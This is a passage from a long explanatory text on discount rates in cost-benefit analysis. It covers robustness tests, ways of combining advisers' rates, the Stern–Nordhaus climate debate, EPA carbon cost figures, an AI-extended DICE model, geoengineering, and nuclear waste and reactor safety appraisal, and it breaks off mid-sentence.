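When Dietz and Matei compared the policies with each other, the stricter limit almost dominated in every pair, with violations of 0.3% to 3.7%. They concluded that only people with "extreme" preferences about time and risk would oppose large emission cuts.

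That conclusion depends on what counts as extreme. The test multiplies how fast the weight on wellbeing is falling at a given date by how much an extra dollar is worth at a given level of consumption, and it limits how much this product can vary. For the 450 ppm limit, the largest product can be at most 260 times the smallest. Pottier (2015), in *Time-Stochastic Dominance and iso-elastic discounted utility functions*, responded by working out which combinations of a constant δ and a constant η satisfy such bounds on the product, since the climate debate is usually about those two numbers.

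To see why this translation matters, consider a rough calculation in which the analysis covers 200 years and consumption is ten times as high in the best outcome as in the worst.

| η | Highest δ within the 260-fold limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.5% |

Nordhaus once used a δ of 3%, which is outside the limit at any of these values of η. A δ of 1% with an η of 2 is also outside it, though few economists would call that combination extreme. The final choice between 450 and 500 ppm allows only a 26-fold variation, but an η of 2 produces a 100-fold variation even with no discounting. People whose values of δ and η fall outside the limit might still favour the strict policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

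There is also a problem with how Dietz and Matei carry out the test. They add up each scenario's payoffs over time before ranking the scenarios, which isn't the same as their proposition. In their first example, they conclude that everyone who is impatient prefers X. But consider someone who mostly cares whether each period's payoff is above zero:

| Chance of a payoff above zero | Periods 0 and 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
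|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Y | 0% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

Y is 50 percentage points ahead in period 2 and only 25 behind in period 3, so this person prefers Y if they are at all impatient. The climate results come from the same procedure, which lets a large gain in one period cancel out poverty in another, so they are weaker evidence about people who particularly want to avoid low consumption in any one period.

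Dietz and Matei acknowledge that researchers lack good data on which preferences are extreme, and that another climate model might give different results. The small violations come largely from a few futures in which the climate is very sensitive and damage rises steeply, so cutting emissions brings enormous gains. For a new technology with a late catastrophe, those futures would count against going ahead.

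### Unanimity, averages and regret

A robustness test amounts to a unanimity rule. If each discount rate represents one adviser, the government acts only when all of them agree. *On Multiple Discount Rates* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) compares this with rules that always produce a decision. The utilitarian rule judges each option by an average of the discounted values the advisers give it, and the maxmin rule uses the lowest of those values.

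Unanimity is hard to reach if every expert has a veto. Millner and Heal (2021) point out in *Choosing the Future* that one respondent to Drupp and colleagues' survey chose zero for both δ and η, while another chose 6% and 4. With 2% growth, a payment of $1 million in 100 years is worth $1 million today to the first and $2 to the second.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is another way to force a decision. Regret is how much less an option achieves than the best option at the same discount rate. The government chooses the option whose largest regret across the range of rates is smallest.

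The next table applies five rules to the invented project without its upfront cost, for three advisers who use discount rates of 1%, 2% and 3%. It applies each rule first to the advisers' NPVs in today's dollars, and then to the same NPVs in year-100 dollars, each compounded at that adviser's own rate.

| Rule | Verdict in today's dollars | Verdict in year-100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | None | None |
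| Majority vote | Refuse, 2 to 1 | Refuse, 2 to 1 |
| Maxmin | Refuse | Refuse |
| Average NPV | Refuse (−$147 billion) | Approve (+$29 billion) |
| Minimax regret | Refuse (regret of $481 billion if approved, $92 billion if refused) | Approve (regret of $1.3 trillion if approved, $1.8 trillion if refused) |

Averages and regrets depend on the date because they compare the size of one adviser's gain with that of another's loss. Weitzman and Gollier resolved the same puzzle for uncertain growth by weighting dollars by marginal utility, but when advisers disagree about ethics, there may be no common unit for comparing their gains and losses. Millner and Heal recognise that their averages need such a unit and that assuming one is a substantial step. Unanimity and voting avoid the problem here because they use only the sign of each adviser's NPV, which is the same at any date.

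Chambers and Echenique assume that everyone has the same utility function and disagrees only about δ. As Millner and Heal explain, one version of their theory scales the advisers' valuations so that all of them put the same value on a constant stream of wellbeing. The planner then averages these valuations using the least favourable weights from a permitted set. The result is an ordinary average if the set contains only one choice of weights, while the most pessimistic adviser decides if it contains every possible choice. How cautious the rule is therefore depends on the permitted set, which somebody still has to choose.

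*Random Discounting and Assessment of Intertemporal Projects* (2025) changes the average in another way, to account for evidence that people don't weight probabilities in proportion to their size.

Averaging also raises Ramsey's worry about rates that vary with the delay again, because generations that each apply the same formula afresh will disagree about earlier plans. A government can avoid this by shifting the weights towards more patient advisers over time. Millner and Heal think it is unreasonable to demand such consistency from groups of people separated by decades or centuries. In one model they describe, committees decide consumption period by period, and a majority always prefers the results of voting to those of averaging because voting follows the member with the median δ.

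Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke extended unanimity to future generations in 2018, requiring a planner to follow a preference only when everyone in the present and all later generations shares it. If the planner also has a constant δ and people's utility functions differ enough, that δ must be lower than any individual's, because each later generation cares about its own time and a planner who respects all of them adds those concerns to the present generation's.

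### Agreement among people who might change their minds

Antony Millner suggested in 2020 that advisers could move closer to agreement without giving up their views. Millner and Heal call such advisers "non-dogmatic". Each accepts that they may later adopt another adviser's theory, and gives weight now to what their future self would want. Under fairly general conditions, they all end up with the same discount rate for the very distant future.

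In a simple version, one adviser uses a δ of 0.5% and the other uses 3%. Each thinks there is a 2.5% chance every year of switching to the other's view. Each adviser therefore discounts wellbeing in year 100 through a hundred yearly steps, and each step mixes the two views a little more.

| Adviser | Average δ over 100 years, no change of mind | Average δ over 100 years, possible change of mind |
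|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Impatient | 3.0% | 1.8% |

Without the mixing, the patient adviser gives wellbeing in a century about 12 times as much weight as the impatient one does, but with it only 1.6 times as much. For longer delays, both advisers' rates approach about 1.5%.

The approach works well for people who are unsure of their ethical views. It is less persuasive for someone who thinks δ must be zero because discounting is a form of discrimination. That person may expect to become more impatient with age, but regard the impatience as a failing to guard against rather than a view that deserves weight now.

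### Changing the project

In robust decision making, a method developed largely by researchers at the RAND Corporation, analysts run a model under many combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which a plan does badly, and look for changes that would protect it under those conditions. They put less effort into combining views.

Whether the invented project passes depends mainly on the discount rate and the expected loss. At 1%, it passes only if the expected loss is below about $0.7 trillion. The limit rises to $1.6 trillion at 2%, $3.8 trillion at 3% and $108 trillion at 7%. The project is therefore most vulnerable when the rate is low and the expected loss exceeds roughly a trillion dollars, which suggests looking for a way to reduce the loss.

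Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year for 30 years and cuts the expected loss to $500 billion. The table gives the NPV of each option in billions of dollars.

| Discount rate | No project | Project as designed | Project with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −481 | +22 |
| 2% | 0 | −52 | +110 |
| 3% | 0 | +92 | +131 |
| 7% | 0 | +122 | +99 |

With the safeguard, the project passes at every rate above about 0.9%. Someone who discounts at 7% would consider the safeguard a waste of $23 billion, but would still prefer the safer project to none. Three advisers who could not agree on the original design would all accept this one. Such an option may not always exist, and the method's results depend on the range of assumptions analysts choose.

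### Who chooses the range?

Choosing the range of rates is itself a value judgement. For the invented project without an upfront cost, only the lowest rate in the range affects the result. If the range starts at 2%, the advisers disagree, and if it starts at 2.5%, they all approve. People who disagreed about the right rate may disagree just as much about the lowest acceptable one.

Minimax regret is just as sensitive. If regrets are measured in today's dollars and the range ends at 7%, the rule rejects the project when the range starts at 1% but accepts it when the range starts at 2%.

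An analyst can avoid part of this problem by reporting the switching rates. "The project passes above 2.25%" is true whichever range the reader prefers, and a minister can see from it exactly which judgement the decision requires. A single switching rate is less useful if different parts of the project need different rates, because a test that applies one rate to everything would miss those combinations. Suppose the benefits arrive in ordinary times but the disaster would leave people poor. At the rates the British recommendations give for ordinary and protective projects, the benefits are worth $196 billion and the loss $678 billion, so the project fails by $482 billion.

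### When the test gives no verdict

Stricter tests more often give no answer. When that happens, a technology that needs a licence cannot be used, but one that is legal until a regulator bans it goes ahead. Neither the invented project nor a ban on it wins unanimous approval between 1% and 3%, so whether it goes ahead depends on which side the law requires to prove its case, even though the costs, benefits and probabilities are the same.

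Suppose the advisers' rates run from 1% to 7%. If nothing has been built, they will all support the project with the safeguard, since it beats doing nothing at every rate. If the original project is already running, they won't agree to add the same safeguard, because the adviser who uses a 7% rate would object. A new plant would therefore have to be safer than an old one only because of the order of events.

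A good argument for refusing by default is that a government can approve a technology later but may be unable to withdraw one already in wide use. Waiting also costs fairly little here. Delaying the whole project by a year produces a loss of $2.7 billion at a 3% rate and a gain of $4.8 billion at 1%. But waiting is only worthwhile if it might change the decision. A few more years of research could show that the expected loss is $500 billion rather than $2 trillion, which would settle the decision for all three advisers who use rates of 1% to 3%.

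## Climate models under different discount rates

A cost-benefit test needs a list of gains and losses for every future year. For climate change, economists have to build this list from forecasts of growth, emissions, temperature and damage over several centuries. They do this with integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a simplified model of the climate. Much of the damage comes long after the emissions that cause it, so the results depend heavily on the discount rate.

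### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a price

The most widely used of these models is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. Weisbach, reviewing one of Nordhaus's books, describes it as circular, because the economy produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and the higher temperature harms the economy. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, set out the equations of the 2023 version, which repeats these steps for each five-year period:

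1. Labour, capital and technology produce the world's output.
2. Production emits carbon dioxide, minus whatever share society pays to avoid.
3. The emissions accumulate and raise the temperature.
4. Warming destroys part of the output. The loss is 3.12% at 3°C and rises with the square of the temperature, so it is about 12.5% at 6°C.
5. People consume or invest what remains, and the investment adds to the next period's capital.

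To find the social cost of carbon, an analyst runs the model twice, the second time with one extra ton of carbon dioxide at the start. The extra ton makes people slightly poorer in later years, and its social cost is the present value of those losses, which the analyst calculates using the discount rate. If the analyst wants the best policy, the discount rate also matters earlier, because the computer searches for the saving and emission cuts that give the highest discounted wellbeing. Under the best policy, the social cost of carbon equals the ideal carbon tax.

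A rough calculation shows how much depends on the rate. Another ton warms the planet by about half a trillionth of a degree, more or less permanently. At 2°C of warming, the DICE damage curve implies that this costs the world about 92 cents a year at the 2020 level of output. If the loss grows with the economy at a rate g and analysts discount it at r, its present value in dollars is

**0.92 / (r − g) = 0.92 / (δ + (η − 1)g)**

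where the second version uses the Ramsey rule. The result depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, because a larger economy has more to lose.

With 2% growth, a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1 give a gap of 0.1 percentage points between the discount rate and the growth rate, and a cost of $920 a ton. Nordhaus's 2016 values, a δ of 1.5% and an η of 1.45, give a gap of 2.4 points and a cost of $38. The $920 figure is too high to take literally because it relies on growth and warming staying the same forever. About four-fifths of it comes from damage more than 200 years away, compared with less than 1% of the $38.

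### Stern against Nordhaus

In October 2006 the British government published the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, led by Nicholas Stern. It concluded that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20% or more, while strong action would cost about 1% a year. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, describes the Review as calling for emission cuts of about 3% a year, starting more or less immediately.

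Stern set η at 1 and δ at 0.1%, and justified δ only by the chance of extinction. With growth of 1.3% a year, the discount rate for money came to 1.4%. Most earlier studies had used much higher rates and recommended what Nordhaus calls a climate-policy ramp, with modest emissions cuts at first and steeper ones later, when people are richer.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, ran DICE with Stern's δ to test how much of the disagreement came from the discount rate. Nordhaus's own δ started at 3% and fell slowly to about 1% over 300 years. The table gives his prices per ton of carbon dioxide, converted from prices per ton of carbon.

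| Calculation | δ | η | Carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon | Per ton of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, Nordhaus's values | 3%, falling | 1 | $17 | $5 |
| DICE, Stern's δ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 | $43 |
| DICE, Stern's δ and a higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 | $5 |
| The Stern Review | 0.1% | 1 | $311 | $85 |

The first two rows differ only in δ, and that difference raises the price about ninefold. Nordhaus found that the best policy under his own values was to cut global emissions by 6% in 2005, 14% in 2050 and 25% in 2100. With Stern's δ, the best policy was to cut them by 50% as early as 2015.

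The Review's carbon price is about 18 times Nordhaus's. Stern's δ accounts for a factor of nine, and the other differences between the two analyses account for a factor of two. Nordhaus could not determine what caused the factor of two because the Review used a different model, PAGE, but he thought its damage estimates were unusually high.

In the third row, Nordhaus kept Stern's δ but raised η until the model again matched actual saving and returns on capital. The price fell almost to its level in the first row. The rough formula explains why. With 2% growth, the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate is 3 percentage points in the first row and 2.6 in the third, but only 0.1 in the second.

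Nordhaus's test therefore shows that a near-zero δ does not by itself imply a high carbon price. It is weaker evidence that the price should be low, because he matched the model to a return on capital of about 5%. That return includes a risk premium, while most evidence on safe long-term rates now supports 1% to 3%. Whether a climate calculation should include the premium depends on the sign of β, which economists dispute.

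### Damage centuries away

Nordhaus points out that in one of the Review's more severe scenarios, the average loss is below 1% of output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The Review converts these losses into a constant yearly loss of 14.4%. The phrase "now and forever" can give the impression that the losses have already begun. William Cline, an economist who supported the Review's general conclusions, was uncomfortable that more than 90% of the Review's estimated damage came after 2200.

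To show how much weight the Review's assumptions put on the distant future, Nordhaus imagines that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce output by 0.01% a year from 2200 onwards. He calculates that, on those assumptions, it would be worth paying about 15% of a year's world consumption, or $7 trillion, to remove the wrinkle today. If there were only a 10% chance that the wrinkle existed, removing the risk would still be worth about $1 trillion. With conventional discounting, it would be worth about 0.0002% of a year's income.

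The $7 trillion result, which Nordhaus calls absurd, is less strange than it sounds. At Stern's δ, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years. With an η of 1, losing a ten-thousandth of consumption in each of those years is as bad as losing a tenth of it in a single year, so someone who counts all generations equally should be willing to pay roughly that much. It is less believable that anyone could identify so small a harm two centuries ahead and be sure that one payment would remove it.

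Nordhaus's objection about saving is harder to answer. With Stern's δ and an η of 1, the best net saving rate in DICE almost doubles, so people would have to cut their consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. A government could avoid this by using the low rate only for climate policy. Nordhaus replies that if the aim is to prevent dangerous warming, limiting the warming directly would be more transparent and efficient.

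### Dasgupta's objection to η

The economist Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ but objected to an η of 1. He calculated that in a simple economy with no technical progress, the Review's values implied that people should save 97.5% of their income. The saving formula in Arrow's lecture gives the same figure if capital earns 4% a year, since 1 − 0.1/4 = 0.975. An η of 2 halves the saving rate to about 49%, and an η of 3 reduces it to about 33%.

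The extreme result, like Arrow's own figures, depends on the simple model. A later calculation, using the kind of production function found in both Stern's and Nordhaus's work, gave saving rates of 25% to 32% with the Review's values. These rates are high, but some countries save as much.

Dasgupta also argued that Stern gave too little weight to inequality. With an η of 1, a 1% fall in income reduces a person's wellbeing by the same amount whether they are rich or poor. The Review expected consumption per person to grow from about $7,600 a year to $94,000 by 2200. After the 13.8% loss in the severe scenario, consumption would still be $81,000, more than ten times the 2006 level. Stern was therefore asking one generation to make sacrifices for a much richer one, which seems more reasonable with an η of 1 than with a higher η.

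In later debate Stern accepted there was a case for a higher η, but he pointed out that it would also apply to rich and poor people alive today. With an η of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. People who use that value to justify low spending on climate should also support very large transfers from rich countries to poor ones today, but few do.

The choice of η can matter as much as the choice of δ. At 2% growth, raising η from 1 to 2 raises the discount rate in the formula by two percentage points, the same as raising δ by two points.

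### Weitzman's verdict

Martin Weitzman agreed with Nordhaus that the discount rate drove the Review's formal results. He suggested 2% for both δ and growth, and 2 for η, as typical values among Stern's critics. These values give a discount rate of 6%. At that rate, a loss a century away has a hundredth of the present value it has at Stern's 1.4%.

He reduced the dispute to one sum. Suppose that spending 1% of output now removes damage of 5% of output in 100 years. The ratio of benefits to costs is

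**5e^(−100(r − g))**

The benefit-cost ratio is 4.5 with Stern's values, so the policy easily passes, but about 0.1 with the critics' values. The policy breaks even when the discount rate is 1.6 percentage points above the growth rate. Weitzman also considered Stern's damage estimate high and his cost estimate low. If the damage is 3% and the cost 2%, the ratio at Stern's rate is still about 1.4, so the policy still passes.

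Weitzman only partly agreed with the critics. He thought that allowing for uncertainty about the right discount rate lowers it from 6% or 7% to perhaps 2% to 4%. With the Review's growth forecast of 1.3%, the benefit-cost ratio is 2.5 at a rate of 2% and 0.3 at a rate of 4%.

Weitzman also thought both sides were focusing on the wrong part of the problem. Estimates available in 2007 gave roughly a 3% chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century, and nobody had good evidence about how much damage that would do. He therefore saw cutting emissions more as insurance against disaster than as an investment with an average return, an idea he later took to its extreme in the dismal theorem. He left open whether the Stern Review was right for the right reasons.

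Weitzman's practical advice was more cautious than Stern's. He recommended that governments increase emission cuts steadily, look for early warning signs of disaster, and decide after 10 or 20 years whether to do much more. This approach depends on warnings arriving in time to help, and he acknowledged that they might not.

### The official American figures

American agencies use the social cost of carbon to decide whether rules on cars, power stations and appliances are worth their cost. Before 2023 the main federal estimate was $51 per ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, at a 3% discount rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its replacement on 2 December 2023, according to Bledsoe, Homrighausen and Detrich. The table gives some of the new estimates in 2020 dollars, from *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

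| Year of emission | 2.5% rate | 2% rate | 1.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

Lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% almost triples the cost of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. EPA's central estimate is $190, more than three times the earlier $51.

EPA changed more than the discount rate. Maureen Cropper, a peer reviewer whose comments appear in EPA (2023), lists four steps in the calculation: forecasting population, output and emissions; working out the effect on the climate; estimating the damage; and discounting. EPA updated all four. It used a newer model called GIVE, which Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* describes as a joint product of that research institute and the University of California, Berkeley.

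The older federal estimates included a figure of $76 at 2.5%, which allows a comparison at the same rate.

| Change | Cost of a ton emitted in 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the rate from 3% to 2.5% in the old models | $51 to $76 | 1.5 times |
| Replace the old models, keeping 2.5% | $76 to $120 | 1.6 times |
| Lower the rate from 2.5% to 2% in the new models | $120 to $190 | 1.6 times |

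The lower rate therefore multiplies the estimate by about 2.4, and the other updates multiply it by 1.6. A figure from New York State gives a similar split. The Institute for Policy Integrity lists the state's central value for 2020 as $125. New York uses a 2% rate and appears to have applied it to the older federal models. If so, the rate alone raised the estimate from $51 to $125, and the other updates raised it to $190.

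This division slightly understates the role of discounting. The old estimates used the same rate in every year, but EPA's 2% applies only to the near future. EPA's central estimate sets δ at 0.2% and η at 1.24, so the rate falls in simulations where growth is slow. Part of the increase attributed to new models therefore comes from the effect of uncertain growth on the discount rate.

EPA averaged the results of three ways of estimating damage. At any given discount rate, the highest of the three exceeded the lowest by less than 20%. The uncertainty about the damage may be larger than that, because the estimates still leave out many kinds of climate damage, as EPA (2024) acknowledges.

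The official figure has since lost most of its influence. During Donald Trump's first term, agencies counted only damage inside the United States, which reduced the 2020 value to about $7 at a 3% discount rate and $1 at 7%. In January 2025, Trump disbanded the group that coordinated the federal estimates, and the EPA later announced plans to overhaul the calculation. In a May 2025 memo, the White House told agencies to assign a dollar value to greenhouse gas emissions only where a law plainly requires it.

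Under that policy, most federal cost-benefit analyses in 2026 leave the damage from emissions out of their totals. A rule that avoids 100 million tons of emissions would be credited with $19 billion in benefits at $190 a ton, or $5.1 billion at $51. With no price on emissions, it is credited with nothing for avoiding them, as it would be under an infinitely high discount rate.

### New damages, new climate science

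In the 2016 version of DICE, the best policy allows about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets* (2020), Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the model's carbon cycle, its calculation of warming and its damage estimates. They then ran it with the values of δ and η that individual experts gave in Drupp and colleagues' survey. The best policy kept warming within 2°C under about three-quarters of the experts' views, and within 1.5°C under about a third.

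This result depends on all the changes together, so it doesn't show that the lower rates were responsible. Nicole Glanemann, Sven Willner and Anders Levermann also found in 2020 that about 2°C was the best limit, mainly by replacing the damage estimates. So either a lower discount rate or higher damage estimates can justify strong climate policy, and people who disagree about δ may still agree on the policy. The last section described similar support from a different method, Dietz and Matei's finding that strict emission limits almost dominate business as usual.

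Nordhaus and Lesley Barrage updated DICE again in 2023. Its discount rate now changes over time to reflect uncertainty about growth and the risk of climate investments. Ye and colleagues replace this rate with one based on constant values of δ and η. When AI has no special role, they find a best carbon price of $69 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2025 and warming of about 2.6°C this century, compared with 3.5°C in the 2016 version.

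### Adding AI to DICE

Ye and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, then add an AI sector to the model. AI raises productivity and automates work. It also uses energy, helps other industries reduce emissions, and improves protection against climate damage, for example through better flood warnings. Without AI, economic growth per person is about 1.8% a year by 2100. Growth rises to 2.1% if AI resembles earlier information technology, and to 4.1% if AI resembles an industrial revolution.

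In both cases AI adds to emissions overall. If climate policy stays weak, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the first case and 0.8°C in the second. The next table shows how the results change with the discount rate and with two other estimates of climate damage. The carbon prices are those under the best policy. The last two columns show the climate losses caused by AI under weak policy, as a share of its benefits.

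| Assumptions | Carbon price in 2025, modest AI | Carbon price in 2025, revolutionary AI | Share of gains lost, modest AI | Share of gains lost, revolutionary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' average (δ = 1.1%, η = 1.35) | $53 | $36 | 21% | 27% |
| Philosophers' average | $55 | $37 | 22% | 27% |
| Stern (δ = 0.1%, η = 1) | $118 | $76 | 32% | 45% |
| Nordhaus, 2016 (δ = 1.5%, η = 1.45) | $40 | $29 | 17% | 18% |
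| Economists' average, lower damage | $29 | $19 | 5% | 25% |
| Economists' average, higher damage | $599 | $313 | 106% | 45% |

For modest AI, the carbon price varies by a factor of about 3 with the discount rate and about 20 with the damage estimate. The benefits of AI exceed its climate losses at all four discount settings, except for modest AI with the higher damage estimate, where the losses are slightly larger. In this model, then, evidence about damage would be more useful than agreement on the discount rate.

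Revolutionary AI leads to higher emissions than modest AI but a lower carbon price in 2025, partly because faster growth raises the discount rate under the Ramsey rule. With the economists' average values, the rate is about 3.5% when growth is 1.8% and about 6.6% when growth is 4.1%. By 2100, the larger economy and higher emissions outweigh this effect, and the best carbon price is $557 with revolutionary AI, compared with $291 with modest AI.

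Climate policy greatly affects the comparison. With the economists' average values, the best carbon tax reduces the climate losses to 3.6% of the gains from modest AI and 1.1% of those from revolutionary AI. As with the safeguard in the last section, changing the project affects the result more than the choice of discount rate does. The study covers only AI's effects on the economy and the climate, so it leaves out any catastrophe that AI might cause directly.

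### Solar geoengineering and sudden termination

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, probably with tiny particles (aerosols) released into the stratosphere. The cooling would begin quickly and cost little compared with replacing fossil fuels. But the particles fall out of the air within a couple of years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If society used them instead of cutting emissions, carbon dioxide would continue to build up. If war or political collapse then stopped the releases, decades of postponed warming would occur very quickly.

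Marlos Goes, Nancy Tuana and Klaus Keller examined the danger of a sudden stop in *The economics (or lack thereof) of aerosol geoengineering* (2011). They used a simple integrated assessment model in which fast warming does more damage than slow warming and the aerosols themselves can cause harm. They found that replacing emission cuts with geoengineering could fail a cost-benefit test over a wide range of assumptions, because the damage from a sudden stop could outweigh the savings. They also objected that it would benefit people now by passing a risk to later generations.

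In *Reexamining the economics of aerosol geoengineering* (2013), Eric Bickel and Shubham Agrawal changed that analysis's assumptions about the conditions under which society would use geoengineering, and found that it could pass a cost-benefit test in many of the same scenarios.

In this invented example, the discount rate and the response to a stop can each change whether geoengineering passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose geoengineering saves 1% of world output a year in avoided emission cuts and has a 1% chance each year of stopping permanently. A stop costs 2% of a year's output for every year the programme has run, so a stop after 50 years costs a full year's output. The last column halves this loss, perhaps because society can cut emissions quickly or protect people from the worst effects. The results are percentages of one year's output today.

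| Discount rate minus growth rate | NPV, full loss | NPV, half the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points (Stern) | −74% | +8% |
| 1 point | 0% | +25% |
| 1.8 points (economists' average) | +10% | +23% |
| 4 points (Weitzman's typical critic) | +12% | +16% |

With the full loss, the programme passes only if the discount rate is more than one percentage point above the growth rate, but with half the loss it passes in every row. Nobody has run such a programme, so there is no record for estimating the chance of a stop or the damage it would do.

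A low discount rate counts against geoengineering as a replacement for emission cuts, but could favour it as an addition to them. If society has already reduced emissions, the aerosols mask less warming, so a sudden stop does less harm, and the cooling still prevents damage until then.

Weitzman considered a third use, as an emergency measure if a climate disaster had begun. He asked how its extreme risks compared with the disaster's, and suggested studying aerosols whose effects would wear off naturally. In an emergency, much of the benefit would come within a few years, so the cost-benefit result would depend less on the discount rate and more on whether the aerosols worked and whether society could safely stop using them later.

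## Nuclear waste and reactor safety appraisals

Like solar geoengineering, storing nuclear waste above ground works only while someone maintains it. Burying the waste costs more at the start but should need little attention afterwards. France faces this choice for about 83,000 cubic metres of highly radioactive or long-lived waste. The better option depends on the discount rate and on whether French society will still be looking after the waste in several centuries.

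### The French repository

Cigéo is a planned nuclear waste repository 500 metres underground. Construction would take about 10 years. Workers would move the waste in over the following century and seal the site for good around 2150. The total cost is €25.5 billion before discounting. The main alternative is to keep the waste at or near the surface and repackage it periodically, which would cost about €100 million a year for ever.

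Cherbonnier, Gollier and Pommeret (2025), in *Stress discounting*, compare the two options using only two economic futures. In the normal scenario, consumption grows by 2% a year. In the stress scenario, which has a probability of 4.36%, consumption halves immediately and then grows by only 0.2% a year. With δ at zero and η at 2, the Ramsey rule gives discount rates of 4% and 0.4%. Halving consumption also makes an extra euro worth four times as much, so the analyst multiplies everything in the stress scenario by four. If B_t is a project's net benefit in year t of the normal scenario and S_t is its net benefit in the stress scenario, the present value is

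**PV = 0.9564 × Σ B_t e^(−0.04t) + 0.0436 × 4 × Σ S_t e^(−0.004t)**

Suppose a project costs 1 today and pays 3 in 50 years in either scenario. The payoff has a present value of 0.82, so the project fails. Another project costs the same but pays 2.9 in the normal scenario and 5.2 in the stress scenario. Its average payoff is also 3, but its present value is 1.12, so it passes.

The stress scenario is unlikely, but it strongly affects the present value of distant effects. A certain euro in 100 years is worth less than 2 cents today in the normal scenario and €2.68 in the stress scenario. The probability-weighted average is about 13 cents, which is equivalent to discounting at 2% a year, and the stress scenario accounts for 87% of that average. Cherbonnier and his co-authors chose the 4.36% probability of the stress scenario and the 0.2% growth rate partly to produce the 2% discount rate, so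 the 4.36% is not a forecast of economic collapse. They call their choice of values purely illustrative.

The next table gives their results for the French waste, in billions of euros.

| Present value of costs | Normal scenario | Stress scenario | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigéo | 10.19 | 51.73 | 12.00 |
| Surface storage | 4.22 | 95.05 | 8.18 |
| Surface storage, with assumed damage | 4.22 | 242.23 | 14.62 |

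The study assumes that the cost of surface storage rises by 0.8% when incomes rise by 1%. In the normal scenario, the yearly cost of €100 million therefore grows by 1.6% a year. At a discount rate of 4%, its present value is about €100 million / 0.024, or €4.2 billion. In the stress scenario, cheaper labour and materials cut the yearly cost to about €57 million, which then grows by 0.16% a year. At a discount rate of 0.4%, its present value is about €57 million / 0.0024, or €23.8 billion, and multiplying this by four gives about €95 billion.

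On these costs alone, surface storage is €3.8 billion cheaper than Cigéo. But a society in long-term decline might stop maintaining the stores, and radioactive material could leak. To allow for this, the study adds €150 million a year of damage to health and the environment in the stress scenario, which makes surface storage the more expensive option.

### How much depends on the assumed damage?

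Cherbonnier and colleagues say they have no estimate of the damage and argue only that a leak would probably cost much more than the storage itself. Damage of €150 million a year adds €6.44 billion to the expected cost, and the gap without it is €3.82 billion, so the two options break even at about €89 million a year. If the economic shock comes 20 years later, the break-even figure rises to about €141 million, and at €150 million Cigéo is only narrowly the better option.

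The calculation may also count some costs twice. The €95 billion includes full maintenance in the stress scenario, but the damage is supposed to occur because people have abandoned that maintenance. If they stopped paying for it at the start, the expected cost of surface storage would be about €10.5 billion even with the assumed damage, still less than the cost of Cigéo. The two options would then tie at about €186 million a year. The actual cost may fall between these cases, since people might keep up some of the maintenance and still suffer leaks.

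The probability of the stress scenario matters just as much. Changing it also changes the discount rate for a safe benefit in 100 years. The table gives both this rate and the damage needed for a tie. The damage figures are again based on the study's assumption that maintenance continues.

| Probability of stress scenario | Implied safe rate over 100 years | Yearly damage at which the options tie |
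|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1% | €560 million |
| 2% | 2.6% | €250 million |
| 4.36% | 2.0% | €89 million |
| 10% | 1.3% | €11 million |

The damage needed to justify Cigéo varies about fiftyfold across the range of roughly 1% to 3% that most evidence supports. Above a probability of about 12%, Cigéo is cheaper even if surface storage causes no damage.

With a single discount rate, steady economic growth and costs that rise by 1.6% a year, surface storage has a present cost of about €25 billion at a 2% discount rate, and Cigéo less than €23 billion. At 3%, surface storage costs about €7 billion and Cigéo more than €10 billion. Cigéo is therefore cheaper at 2% without any assumed damage, whereas under stress discounting surface storage is cheaper until the damage is added. This is because maintenance becomes cheaper when people are poor, so avoiding its cost provides little insurance against hard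 times. Avoiding a leak provides much better insurance if leaks are more likely in such times.

Ignoring effects after 125 years, as Britain does, could also change the comparison. It would remove about 40% of the expected cost of surface storage but very little of Cigéo's, because the repository would close at about that time.

In a limited test with payoffs 15 years away, the method gave present values within 10% of those from models in which a disaster can strike in any year. This provides little evidence of its accuracy over several centuries. EDF, which runs France's nuclear plants, indirectly funded some of the research, and the cost figures come from ANDRA, the agency responsible for Cigéo.

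### What an averted reactor accident is worth

Most of the benefit of a reactor safety measure comes during the plant's remaining life, so discounting has less time to compound. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out how to value such measures in the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. For public health, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Estimate how far the measure reduces the yearly probability of an accident.
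2. Multiply that reduction by the radiation dose an accident would give to everyone within 50 miles. The unit is the person-rem, so 1,000 people who each receive a dose of one rem count as 1,000 person-rem.
3. Multiply the averted dose by a sum of money per person-rem.
4. Discount the yearly benefit over the plant's remaining life.

If the measure would instead make an accident less harmful, the analyst compares the expected dose before and after the change. In either case, the present value is

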